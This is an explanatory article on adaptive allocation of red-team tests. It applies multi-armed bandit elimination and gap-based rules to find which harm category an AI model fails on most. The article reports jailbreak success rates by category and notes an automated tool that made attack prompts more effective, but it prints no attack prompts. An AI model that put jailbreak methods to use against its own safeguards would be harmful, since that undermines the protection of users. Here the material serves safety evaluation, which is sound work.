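# Adaptive allocation of red-team tests to find a model's weakest harm category

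## What does it mean to find a model's weakest harm category, and what makes it hard?

Adaptive allocation of red-team tests is a method for finding the kind of harmful request that an AI model handles worst. In red-teaming, testers write prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, such as a plan for a fraud or encouragement to self-harm, and record whether the model complies. Each test takes a tester's time, a reviewer's time or computing power, so an evaluator can run only a limited number. With adaptive allocation, the evaluator looks at the results as they come in and moves the remaining tests towards the kinds of harm that could still turn out to be the worst, instead of spreading the tests evenly over all of them. The rules for doing this come from the theory of multi-armed bandits, a part of statistics and machine learning about repeated choices among options of unknown value.

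### Harm categories, graders and rates

A harm category is a class of harmful behaviour that an evaluator tests and scores separately. One current list is in AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed set of tests with a common scoring rule) from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a draft with 13 categories, only seven of which had tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 categories and tests for all of them. MLCommons still lists the same 12.

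The category names are broader than the rules behind them. A response may describe suicide or give information about it, but it violates the rule if it enables, encourages or endorses the act. Fraud falls under nonviolent crimes, along with theft, drug offences and hacking. MLCommons calls the categories "hazards" because the tests examine what a model writes and don't measure whether harm follows.

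AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for developers to practise on and a secret one for official scores. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Within a category, half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and half imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a pretext, such as being a researcher. This is equal allocation, because every category gets the same number of tests regardless of early results.

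A grader then decides whether each response is harmful. The grader can be a person, a classifier or another language model. AILuminate uses a panel of language models, and people check a small share of its verdicts. Graders make mistakes, and sometimes they make many. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) chose a grader for a later test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). In a trial set, it passed 17.1 percent of the harmful responses as harmless and flagged 29.7 percent of the harmless ones as harmful. It was the best compromise among the five graders they tried.

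A model's weakest harm category is the one with the highest true harmful-response rate, which is the probability that one test in the category, under a stated procedure, produces a response that the grader marks as harmful. The evaluator cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by dividing the number of harmful verdicts by the number of tests.

The words "under a stated procedure" are important. Goel and colleagues ran 1,200 AILuminate prompts on 39 models with downloadable weights, first as written and then rewritten with various jailbreak tactics. The table shows harmful-response rates, calculated from their safe-response rates and averaged over the 39 models.

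| Category | Plain prompts (% harmful) | Jailbreak prompts (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 40.7 | 47.1 |
| Violent crimes | 24.8 | 44.2 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1 | 43.6 |
| Defamation | 18.2 | 41.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1 | 41.3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.7 | 40.9 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 17.7 | 40.0 |
| Sex-related crimes | 18.1 | 38.1 |
| Hate | 11.1 | 36.8 |
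| Privacy | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal) | 15.1 | 35.4 |
| Intellectual property | 11.9 | 34.1 |

With plain prompts, sexual content is the weakest category by more than 14 points, and self-harm is second. Under jailbreaks, sexual content is still the weakest, but only by about 3 points, while self-harm drops to fifth and weapons move from fifth to third. A claim about the weakest category therefore has to state how the model was tested.

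Part of that procedure is the trial unit, which is whatever counts as one test. It can be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or everything one tester tries in a campaign. The choice can change a rate by a factor of about ten. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the specialist testing company Gray Swan, reports 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million messages from contest participants, or 2.8 percent per message. Of the 4,508 people who sent those messages, 1,179 (26 percent) achieved at least one break.

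A model's weakest category also depends on how the tester divides harms into categories. Gray Swan scores chemical and biological weapons separately, while AILuminate has one category for all indiscriminate weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan gives a break rate of 1.4 percent on chemical requests and 2.9 percent on biological ones. A category that mixed the two evenly would show about 2.2 percent and hide the higher rate on biological requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a taxonomy with five broad areas, including cybersecurity and bias. The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses seven groups, built mostly from AILuminate's 12.

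The weakest category is also not necessarily the most dangerous. Sexual content ranks first in both columns of the table, yet Ghosh and colleagues class it as a contextual hazard, one that some applications may want and can switch off. A developer may worry far more about a model that fails on 2 percent of weapons requests than about one that writes erotica on 40 percent of requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, while 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Benchmarks typically publish these proportions without confidence intervals, so when two categories are a point or two apart, readers can't tell whether their order would hold in a second run.

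### The task as a bandit problem

Bandit theory takes its name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, and each coin buys one pull of one arm. In red-teaming, each harm category is an arm and each test is a pull. A harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so an arm's average is the category's harmful-response rate. The arm with the highest average, which bandit papers call the best arm, is therefore the model's weakest category.

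K is the number of categories and T is the budget, the total number of tests. Naming the arm with the highest average from noisy pulls is called best-arm identification, or pure exploration. Statisticians have studied it since the 1950s as "ranking and identification problems", according to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). It has two standard versions. With a fixed budget, the evaluator has T tests and wants the smallest possible chance of naming the wrong category. With fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses an acceptable chance of error, say 5 percent, and wants to reach it with as few tests as possible. A team with a contract for a set number of tests has the fixed-budget problem.

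The translation into bandits rests on three assumptions.

Each category's failure rate is assumed to stay fixed, a condition called stationarity. The model must be as likely to fail on test 2,900 as on test 1, and the testers must not get better at attacking it. This is easy to doubt, because Ghosh and colleagues report preliminary work in which an automated tool raised a prompt's effectiveness from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five refinement steps.

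Tests are independent, meaning that if you know the category's rate, the outcome of one test doesn't help you predict the next. Twenty rewordings of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they don't count as twenty independent tests.

The evaluator can also choose freely which category to test next. This is easy with a large stock of ready-made prompts but much harder with human testers, because a chemist hired to test weapons questions cannot take over self-harm conversations at short notice.

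The standard theory takes all of this for granted, and so do the calculations below.

### Why close rates are expensive to separate

For example, a model might have six harm categories, A to F, with true harmful-response rates of 12, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 percent. The evaluator does not know these rates and has T = 3,000 tests to find the weakest category, which is A. The gap of any other category, written Δ, is A's rate minus that category's rate. For B, the gap is 3 percentage points, or 0.03.

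The number of tests needed to put two categories in the right order depends on the gap between their rates and on how much the results vary by chance. Suppose the evaluator runs n tests in each category, and the true rates are p and q, with p larger by Δ. The outcome of a single test with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the two observed rates has mean Δ and variance V/n, where V = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(V/n). The evaluator gets the order wrong when the observed difference falls below zero, which requires a chance deviation of more than Δ, or Δ/√(V/n) standard errors.

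For large n these deviations follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. On that curve, a deviation of more than 2.33 standard errors in one direction has a probability of 1 percent. So to hold the risk of a wrong order at 1 percent, Δ must be 2.33 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n = 2.33² × V / Δ², or about 5.4 × V / Δ².

The gap enters as a square because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. If the gap halves, the standard error has to halve too, which takes four times as many tests. The risk level matters far less, because lowering it from 5 percent to 1 percent only doubles n.

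| Category | True rate | Gap to A | 1/Δ² | Tests needed in A and in this category for a 1% risk of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | – | – | – |
| B | 9% | 0.03 | 1,111 | about 1,130 each |
| C | 5% | 0.07 | 204 | about 170 each |
| D | 3% | 0.09 | 123 | about 90 each |
| E | 2% | 0.10 | 100 | about 70 each |
| F | 1% | 0.11 | 83 | about 50 each |

Separating A from B takes more than twenty times as many tests as separating A from F. It also takes slightly more prompts than the 1,000 that either AILuminate set has for a category.

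Real gaps can be much smaller than 3 points. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan gives break rates of 5.7 percent on chemical requests and 6.2 percent on biological ones. If those were the true rates, an evaluator would need about 24,000 tests in each area to rank them correctly with 99 percent confidence. For GPT-6.2 Astra, with rates of 1.4 and 2.9 percent, about 1,000 tests in each would be enough. Astra's gap is three times as wide, which reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of nine. The rest of the reduction comes from its lower break rates, which make results vary less from test to test.

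However, as models become safer, finding their weakest category takes more tests if the gaps between categories shrink along with the violation rates. AILuminate reserves its top grade, "Excellent", for systems with at most 0.1 percent violating responses, a level at which 1,000 prompts produce one violation on average. Telling a category at 0.1 percent from one at 0.2 percent, with the same 1 percent risk of error, takes about 16,000 tests in each. Models have not yet reached "Excellent". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, and every model tested did worse under jailbreaks.

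Bandit theory sums up the difficulty of a whole set of categories in one number, the hardness H1. It is the sum of 1/Δ² over all categories except the weakest. For the six categories,

H1 = 1,111 + 204 + 123 + 100 + 83, or about 1,621.

B alone contributes 1,111 to H1, more than two thirds of the total. If only B's rate changed, from 9 to 10.5 percent, its contribution would quadruple to 4,444 and H1 would rise to nearly 5,000. If B's rate equalled A's, the two categories would tie as weakest, H1 would be infinite, and no number of tests could tell them apart.

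H1 determines how fast errors shrink as the test budget grows. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses the same sum, called H, as the complexity of identifying the best arm. For a simple elimination rule, which drops categories from testing at set points, the expected error there shrinks in proportion to exp(−cT/(H ln K)), where T is the number of tests, K is the number of categories, and c is a constant. A problem with twice the H1 therefore needs about twice the tests to reach the same expected error.

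Jailbreaks can make the weakest category harder to find. For a hypothetical model whose rates equal the averages in the table from Goel and colleagues, H1 is about 250 with plain prompts and about 3,400 under jailbreaks, because the attacks raise most of the other categories' rates nearly to the level of sexual content. Individual models will differ from these averages, perhaps widely, and the averages contain grader error. Still, an increase in H1 makes sense, because attacks that work on every category bring the rates closer together.

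H1 leaves out the variance V. Under jailbreaks, the hypothetical model's two weakest categories are about 3 points apart, as A and B are, and they add almost the same amount to H1 as A and B do (1,126 against 1,111). But separating them takes about 3,000 tests each instead of 1,130, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is near 50 percent. H1 is therefore a good guide to which of two problems is harder when their rates are similar, but a poor way to calculate the exact number of tests.

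### What equal allocation achieves

Equal allocation gives each of the six categories 500 tests. On average the evaluator then sees 60 harmful responses in A and 45 in B. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500), or about 0.0194.

The true difference of 0.03 is about 1.55 standard errors. On the normal curve, a chance deviation at least that large in the wrong direction has a probability of about 6 percent, assuming the evaluator breaks exact ties with a coin toss. About one evaluation in sixteen would therefore rank B above A and lead the developer to fix the wrong category.

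B is practically the only category that could be mistaken for A. C would look weaker than A only if random error exceeded a gap of four standard errors, which happens a few times in 100,000. The observed order of A and C is close to certain long before the 500th test, and the order of A and each of D, E and F is settled even sooner. Yet C, D, E and F receive 2,000 of the 3,000 tests. Reducing the risk of confusing A and B to 1 percent while testing all categories equally would take about 6,800 tests in total, and two thirds of the additional tests would again go to these four categories.

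The probability of error treats all wrong answers alike, whether the evaluator names B or F. A second measure, simple regret, measures how bad the mistake is. It is the true rate of the weakest category minus the true rate of the category the evaluator names, which is 3 points for B and 11 for F. Simple regret is the better guide for an evaluator who would be content with any category close to the worst, and it makes the 6 percent risk of naming B look less alarming.

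### Why hunting for failures is a different task

The best-known bandit rules are designed to collect as much reward as possible during testing, rather than to identify the best arm. This is usually called minimising cumulative regret, which is the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. In red-teaming the reward is a harmful response, so these rules are designed to find as many failures as possible. Some teams want that, for instance to gather examples for retraining the model. But such a rule may not reliably identify the weakest category, even though it sends most of its tests there.

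A rule that hunts for failures sends most tests to the weakest category, but this can make it harder to tell which category is weakest. Suppose the rule runs 2,500 tests in A, the weakest category, and 100 in each of the other five. It finds about 320 failures, twice the 160 that equal allocation finds. But the evaluator now has a very precise estimate of A's failure rate and a very imprecise one of B's. The uncertainty about B carries over into the comparison, so the standard error of the difference between A and B rises to about 0.029, and the chance that B appears to have the higher failure rate rises from 6 percent to about 15.

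Theorists have proved that this conflict is general. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) separates the player's exploration from the later evaluation of the player's recommendation. In a medical trial the two coincide, because every patient in the trial also needs a good treatment, so cumulative regret is the right measure. In a red-team test, by contrast, a harmful answer to a tester does no damage, and the evaluator gains only information by avoiding safe categories.

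*Regret Analysis* quotes the inequality that proves this: the simple regret is always at least exp(−CR), where R is the cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. A rule with small R therefore cannot have a very small simple regret. The best failure-hunting rules keep R growing only as fast as the logarithm of T, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than some power of 1/T. Equal allocation finds fewer failures, but its simple regret shrinks exponentially in T, so with enough tests it is better at identifying the weakest category.

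Neither plan suits the six categories well, because one runs too many tests on C to F and the other runs too few on B. If the evaluator ran 1,300 tests on A, 1,300 on B and 100 on each of the rest, the risk of naming the wrong category would fall to about 1 percent with the same total of 3,000 tests. But choosing that split in advance requires already knowing that A and B are the leading candidates. Otherwise, the evaluator has to learn from the early tests which categories can safely be dropped.

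## How do elimination rules concentrate tests on the leading categories?

Elimination rules concentrate tests by dropping categories in phases. In each phase, the evaluator tests the remaining categories equally up to a set point, then drops the category with the lowest observed harmful-response rate and gives its share of later tests to the others. The length of each phase depends only on K and T, so the evaluator can schedule every phase before the first test, and the results determine only which categories drop out.

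### Successive Rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced the standard rule of this kind, Successive Rejects. It has K − 1 phases and drops one category after each:

1. Compute the constant L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).
2. In phase k, test every remaining category until it has n_k tests in total, including those from earlier phases, where n_k = (T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)), rounded up.
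3. Drop the category with the lowest observed rate, breaking ties at random.
4. After phase K − 1, name the one category that is left.

K + 1 − k is the number of categories still in phase k, so a category's total number of tests is inversely proportional to how many categories remain. The rule has no parameter to tune and needs no guess about the rates. With only two categories, it allocates tests equally.

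For the six categories with rates of 12, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 percent and T = 3,000, L is 1.95 and (T − K)/L is about 1,535. Dividing that quotient by 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 gives the timetable.

| Phase | Categories left | Total tests per category | New tests in each | Tests used in the phase | Most likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 256 | 256 | 1,536 | F |
| 2 | 5 | 308 | 52 | 260 | E |
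| 3 | 4 | 384 | 76 | 304 | D |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 128 | 384 | C |
| 5 | 2 | 768 | 256 | 512 | B |

This comes to 2,996 tests, and the evaluator can give the four left over to the finalists.

The early eliminations are quite unreliable, but this hardly affects the final answer. After 256 tests each, E's observed rate is below F's about 18 percent of the time, and the rule may then drop the two in the wrong order. Neither is the weakest category, so the result is the same. The only harmful mistake is dropping A, the weakest category, which happens only if A has the lowest observed rate of the remaining categories. With three categories left, A's observed rate would have to fall below C's, which is about as unlikely as under equal allocation.

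Nearly all the risk of error is therefore in the last comparison, between A and B. With 768 tests in each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1875/768), or about 0.0156, so the true gap of 0.03 is 1.92 standard errors. The chance of wrongly naming B as the weakest category is about 2.7 percent, compared with 6 percent under equal allocation. Equal allocation would need about 4,600 tests in total to match the 2.7 percent error rate.

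Audibert and colleagues also tested Successive Rejects on seven simulated problems with 4 to 30 arms, each with a budget close to its hardness. One problem had six arms, with averages from 0.35 to 0.5, and a budget of 600 pulls. The rule made clearly fewer errors than equal allocation on all seven problems. However, the best arm always averaged 0.5, far above the harmful-response rates of most models on plain prompts.

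### What the error bound guarantees

The proof for Successive Rejects uses a second measure of hardness, H2. It is the largest ratio of a category's rank to its squared gap, with categories ranked from the highest rate to the lowest. The ratios are 2,222 for B, 612 for C, 494 for D, 500 for E and 496 for F, so H2 is 2,222.

H2 explains why the timetable divides by the number of categories left. Suppose i categories remain, including A. At least one of the others must have rank i or lower, because there are only i − 1 higher ranks and A has one of them. If A comes last, that category has beaten it, and that category's gap Δ is at least the gap at rank i. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² tests, which is at most H2/i by the definition of H2. A total proportional to 1/i therefore gives A enough protection in every phase, whatever the gaps are.

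Audibert and colleagues count the smallest gap twice in H1, once for the runner-up and once for the best arm itself, which gives 2,732 for the six categories instead of 1,621. Defined this way, H1 is always at least H2 and at most L × H2.

The theorem says that

probability of error ≤ K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − K) / (L × H2)).

In the example, with 3,000 tests, the bound on the error probability is 15 × exp(−2,994/4,333), or about 7.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 11,700 tests, and it takes about 24,700 to guarantee an error probability of at most 5 percent. Under the normal approximation, however, the rule reaches 5 percent with about 2,200 tests.

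Part of the discrepancy comes from how the proof treats variance. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance deviations of any average of values between 0 and 1. The inequality must therefore hold even for the largest possible variance, 1/4 per test, which occurs at a rate of 50 percent. The variances of A and B are only 0.106 and 0.082. For the final comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of error of up to 50 percent, while the normal approximation gives 2.7 percent.

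The rest comes from a union bound, which adds the probabilities of every possible error as if the errors never overlapped. In phase k, A might lose to any of the k lowest-ranked categories, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 comparisons across the five phases. The final formula uses the 50 percent figure from the A–B comparison for all of them, which gives 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. Using each comparison's own gap and number of tests would give 0.82, which is below 1 but still of no practical use.

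*On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) accounts for the variance by replacing the squared gap in the exponent with a quantity that depends on the distributions of the results. For A and B, this makes the exponent 2.7 times as large. With the same factor of 15 in front, the bound at 3,000 tests would be about 2.4, and lowering it to 5 percent would take about 9,200 tests.

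An evaluator planning a test of this size will therefore learn more from simulating the rule on plausible rates than from the theorem. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks as the budget grows. Little improvement is possible on that rate, because Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) proved in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that no rule can achieve a better order of decay on every problem.

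### Sequential Halving and the reuse of samples

Successive Rejects uses more than half its budget before it drops any category. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed Sequential Halving, which drops categories faster, in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds (rounded up) and drops the lower half of the remaining categories after each round. Six categories take three rounds, which leave three categories, then two, then one. The formula in Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, gives each remaining category 166 tests in the first round, 333 in the second and 500 in the third.

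By the end, A and B have normally had 999 tests each, compared with 768 under Successive Rejects, but the original Sequential Halving rule does no better. Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016) point out in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that Sequential Halving excludes the samples from earlier rounds, while Successive Rejects counts them. The final decision between A and B therefore rests on the last 500 tests in each, the same number as under equal allocation, and the chance of naming B is again about 6 percent. If the evaluator keeps the earlier results, the standard error is √(0.1875/999) and the chance falls to about 1.4 percent without any extra tests.

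Discarding earlier results makes the mathematics easier, because each round's results are then independent of those that decided which categories survived. But the proof for Successive Rejects doesn't require discarding them. It treats each category as having a list of outcomes written in advance, and the evaluator uncovers the first 256, then the first 308, and so on. The chance that A has fewer harmful responses than B among the first 768 entries doesn't depend on how either category survived the earlier rounds. This argument works because the number of tests each surviving category will have had by the end of each round is fixed before testing starts.

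Software that uses the same name for the method may already keep earlier results, which is the sensible choice. Koyamada and colleagues' implementation updates one running average per arm and never resets it. An evaluator using a ready-made version should check whether it keeps earlier results, since this changes the error by a factor of four in the example.

Sequential Halving has a theoretical advantage when there are many categories. Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, quote its error bound as 3 log₂ K × exp(−T / (8 × H2 × log₂ K)). For 1,000 arms, the factor before the exponential is about 30, compared with 499,500 for Successive Rejects. For six categories it is about 8 instead of 15, a small gain that the 8 in the exponent more than cancels. Under this bound, guaranteeing an error probability of at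 most 5 percent would take about 232,000 tests. Lalitha and colleagues attribute the extra 8 to the method of proof, so it is not evidence that the rule itself is worse.

A later paper, *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023), is more encouraging for models with two almost equally weak categories. It bounds the chance that Sequential Halving names a category whose rate is more than a tolerance ε below the highest, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose ε in advance. The bound replaces H2 with a hardness measure that leaves out categories within ε of the highest rate and shrinks when several are within half of ε. With a tolerance of 3 points, the hardness of the example drops from 2,222 to 612. If B's rate were 11.9 percent, H2 would be 2 million and finding the exact winner would be impractical, but the hardness of finding a category within 3 points would be only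 306.

Lalitha and colleagues also changed how the rule divides tests within a round. Their version allocates tests in proportion to each category's variance, which makes all the estimates equally precise, so a category that almost never fails needs few tests. If the evaluator knew the variances in the example, the first round would give A 360 tests and F only 34. The last round would give A 563 and B 437, which produces the same standard error as 500 each. Because of this, and because the published rule also ignores earlier rounds, it would still name B about 6 percent of the time. Keeping all results would reduce that to about 0.8 percent. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the variances during testing, and the guarantees for the version that does this assume bell-shaped noise, which poorly describes a category with one failure in 100 tests.

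Red teams often send prompts and grade responses in bulk. Sequential Halving suits this better than Successive Rejects because the evaluator has to look at the results only three times instead of five. A fixed-size batch may span two rounds, in which case the evaluator must begin the next round with incomplete results. Koyamada and colleagues proved that their batch version, which finishes testing one category before starting the next, still makes the same choice as the one-at-a-time rule if there are at least four batches per round and enough tests to try every category in the first round. For the example, 12 batches of 250 tests are enough.

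### Balancing the risk across phases

To vary how quickly categories are cut, Shahrampour and colleagues generalised Successive Rejects by dividing the budget by a power p of the number of categories left. The original rule has p = 1. With p = 2, the eliminated categories in the example receive 113, 162, 253 and 449 tests, each finalist receives 1,010, and the error falls to about 1.4 percent. In their simulations, values other than 1 often beat both Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving, but the evaluator has to choose p.

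Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, derived a schedule with no settings to choose. Like the original Successive Rejects, their H1-balanced version keeps every sample and drops one category at a time. Only the phase lengths differ.

The idea is to make every elimination equally safe. With s categories left, A drops out only if it falls below all s − 1 rivals at once. Suppose that the rivals all have the same gap to A. The least unlikely accident is then that A's observed rate drops by (s − 1)/s of the gap while each rival's rises by 1/s of it. Working out the probability of this, and showing that equal gaps are the worst case for a given H1, Khair and Komiyama find that the chance of losing A at this point is at most

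exp(−m / (a_s × σ² × H1)), with a_s = 2s/(s − 1)²,

where m is the number of tests per category so far and σ² is the variance of one test. The risk is the same in every phase if m is proportional to a_s. For six categories a_s is 0.48, and for two it is 4, so the last comparison needs about eight times as many tests per category as the first elimination. Successive Rejects gives it only three times as many. Its early eliminations are safer than they need to be, at the expense of the final one.

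The total for each category when s are left is therefore 1 + (T − K) × a_s/D, with the second term rounded down. D is the sum of a_s from s = 2 to K, with a_2 counted twice because there are two finalists. For K = 6, D is 11.494, and the totals from s = 6 down to s = 2 are 126, 163, 232, 391 and 1,042. With 1,042 tests in each of A and B, the true gap is 2.24 standard errors, and the chance of naming B is about 1.3 percent.

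The table compares the rules on the example, assuming that the categories drop out in their true order. The errors are normal approximations.

| Rule | A and B, each | C | D | E | F | Chance of naming B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 6% |
| Successive Rejects | 768 | 512 | 384 | 308 | 256 | 2.7% |
| Sequential Halving, last round only | 999 (500 counted) | 499 | 166 | 166 | 166 | 6% |
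| Sequential Halving, all results kept | 999 | 499 | 166 | 166 | 166 | 1.4% |
| Power schedule, p = 2 | 1,010 | 449 | 253 | 162 | 113 | 1.4% |
| H1-balanced schedule | 1,042 | 391 | 232 | 163 | 126 | 1.3% |

The differences between the last three rows are too small to matter in practice. All three rules also leave the evaluator with little information about the safest categories, because 126 tests in F produce one or two harmful responses on average.

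The argument for the balanced schedule is an optimality result. Khair and Komiyama score a rule by how fast its error shrinks as T grows, multiplied by H1 to make hard and easy problems comparable, and take the worst score over all problems. For Gaussian arms, whose results follow bell curves with equal variance, no other fixed schedule that drops one arm at a time scores better. For every K, the balanced schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best rate possible for any adaptive rule, and for K = 6 it achieves at least 93 percent. The original Successive Rejects falls towards a quarter of the best rate as K grows. With six categories the difference is much smaller, and the balanced schedule's rate is 1.36 times the original's.

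Yes-or-no test results are not Gaussian, and their variances differ between categories, so the optimality result doesn't apply to them. A bound on the error probability still holds, but it is even looser than the one for Successive Rejects. At 3,000 tests the bound is about 16, and guaranteeing an error probability of at most 5 percent would take about 30,000 tests.

Khair and Komiyama compared the two schedules on twelve simulated problems with 31 to 80 Gaussian arms, running each 10,000 times. The balanced schedule had a lower error rate in ten, and the difference was statistically clear in nine. On a problem built from film ratings, for example, its error rate was 18.3 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for the other schedule.

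The balanced schedule did much worse on one problem, with an error of 15.9 percent against 5.0 percent for the original. This problem had one arm with an average of 1 and 39 arms tied at 0.8. The balanced schedule took only 27 samples from each arm before the first elimination, while the original took 53. With so many rivals at the same distance, the best arm had a real risk of being eliminated early, and eliminated arms cannot return. The balanced schedule took 2,023 samples from each finalist, almost twice as many as the original, but these could not help if the best arm had already been eliminated.

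The six categories are very different from this case, because four of them have rates far below A's. Results for a model under jailbreak attack may be closer to it, since Goel and colleagues' averages put most of the 12 categories within a dozen points of the weakest. But 12 is still far fewer than 40, and it isn't clear at what point the early cuts become too risky. An evaluator who expects many similar rates could simulate both schedules before choosing one.

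An elimination rule doesn't have to drop a category for good. Halve-Then-Greedy, by Li, Jun and colleagues (2026), divides about a third of the budget equally among the arms (here, harm categories) in a first round. It then halves the field repeatedly while keeping all the results, and lets any arm return in a final stage. But it is designed to gather strong evidence that some arm exceeds a target, and its guarantees don't cover identifying the best arm.

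All the timetables that drop categories for good, including the balanced one, give a category its full share of tests until the phase ends, even if it has fallen far behind. Audibert and colleagues noted this weakness in their own rule, which they called "too static". When phase 3 of Successive Rejects ends in the example, A has had about 46 harmful responses, B about 35 and C about 19. C will very probably be dropped next, but it still receives another 128 tests.

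## How do gap-based optimistic rules choose which category to test next?

An optimistic rule would stop testing C much sooner, because it chooses each test after the previous result is known. It scores every category by its observed harmful-response rate plus an allowance for uncertainty, then tests the category with the highest score. The allowance shrinks as the category is tested more. A category can score highly because the model often fails in it or because the evaluator has barely tested it, and one more test is useful in either case. Gap-based rules keep the allowance but replace the rate with a measure of how close the category is to being the weakest.

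### UCB-E and the size of the allowance

Audibert and colleagues published UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration) alongside Successive Rejects. A category with n tests so far has the score

observed rate + √(a/n),

where a is an exploration parameter that the evaluator sets beforehand. After T tests, the evaluator names the category with the highest observed rate.

Rules designed to find as many failures as possible use almost the same formula. When a is of the order of ln T, UCB-E is essentially UCB1, a standard rule for maximizing reward. But identifying the weakest category with an exponentially small probability of error requires a to grow in proportion to T.

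Audibert and colleagues show why with an extreme case. One option returns 1 with a probability of 75 percent and otherwise 0, while all the others return exactly 0.5 every time. Suppose the first 4a pulls of the best option all return 0. Its score is then √(a/4a), or 0.5, and every other option scores higher, so the rule never tries the best one again. The probability of error is therefore at least 4^−(4a+1) for any budget T. This bound stays fixed if a is constant, and falls only as a power of T if a grows like ln T.

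The linear term grows faster than the logarithm, but it can be smaller when the budget is small. The theorem for UCB-E requires *a* to be at most 25/36 × (T − K)/H1, where H1 counts the smallest gap twice and so is 2,732 for the six categories. With 3,000 tests the limit is 0.76, while ln T is 8. The linear term overtakes the logarithm only at about 42,000 tests. In practice, people set *a* higher than the theorem allows. Audibert and colleagues tried one to eight times T/H1, and *UCB Exploration for Fixed-Budget Bayesian Best Arm Identification* (Zhu and Qiu, 2024) used twice T/H1, which is 2.2 in the example.

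If the observed rates equalled the true ones, UCB-E with a = 2.2 would run about 1,890 tests in A and 535 in B. This imbalance is milder than the one that makes failure-hunting rules poor at identifying the weakest category. B would have about a 1.9 percent chance of ending up with the higher observed rate.

### From rates to gaps

Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-Bandit Best Arm Identification*, removed the imbalance with GapE (gap-based exploration). Its score is

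−(estimated gap) + √(a/n).

The leading category's gap is its distance from the runner-up, so the two always have the same estimated gap and GapE tests them about equally. With a = 2.2 and accurate estimates, A and B would get about 1,090 tests each, and the chance of ranking them in the wrong order would be 1.1 percent.

Gabillon and colleagues expect GapE to do as well as UCB-E on a single problem, provided that the leading pair gets enough tests between them. They designed GapE for several identification problems that share one budget, such as finding the worst-served user group within each harm category. In one simulation, the four options in a problem had averages of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3 and received 37, 36, 20 and 7 percent of that problem's pulls.

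UGapE (unified gap-based exploration) makes the comparison between the leader and its rival explicit. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2012), in *Best Arm Identification*, wrote it for finding any number of top options. For a single weakest category it works as follows:

1. Test every category once.
2. For each category k, compute the width w_k = √(a/n_k), the lower bound L_k (observed rate minus w_k) and the upper bound U_k (observed rate plus w_k).
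3. Compute the index B_k, which is the highest upper bound among the *other* categories minus L_k.
4. Take the category with the smallest index as the provisional answer.
5. Take the category with the highest upper bound among the rest as its challenger.
6. Test whichever of these two has the larger width, which is the one with fewer tests so far. Then return to step 2.
7. After T tests, name the provisional answer that had the smallest index at any point in the run.

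If every true rate lies within its bounds, the simple regret from naming category k is at most the index B_k, because no other category's rate can exceed the highest upper bound and k's own rate cannot be below L_k. Step 7 is needed because the last provisional answer may have a larger index, and therefore a weaker guarantee, than an earlier one.

### One step by hand

Suppose the evaluator has run 120 tests in category A, with 14 harmful responses, and 100 tests in each of categories B to F, with 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 harmful responses respectively. With a = 1, the width is 1/√n, or 10 percentage points after 100 tests. All values except the number of tests are in percent or percentage points.

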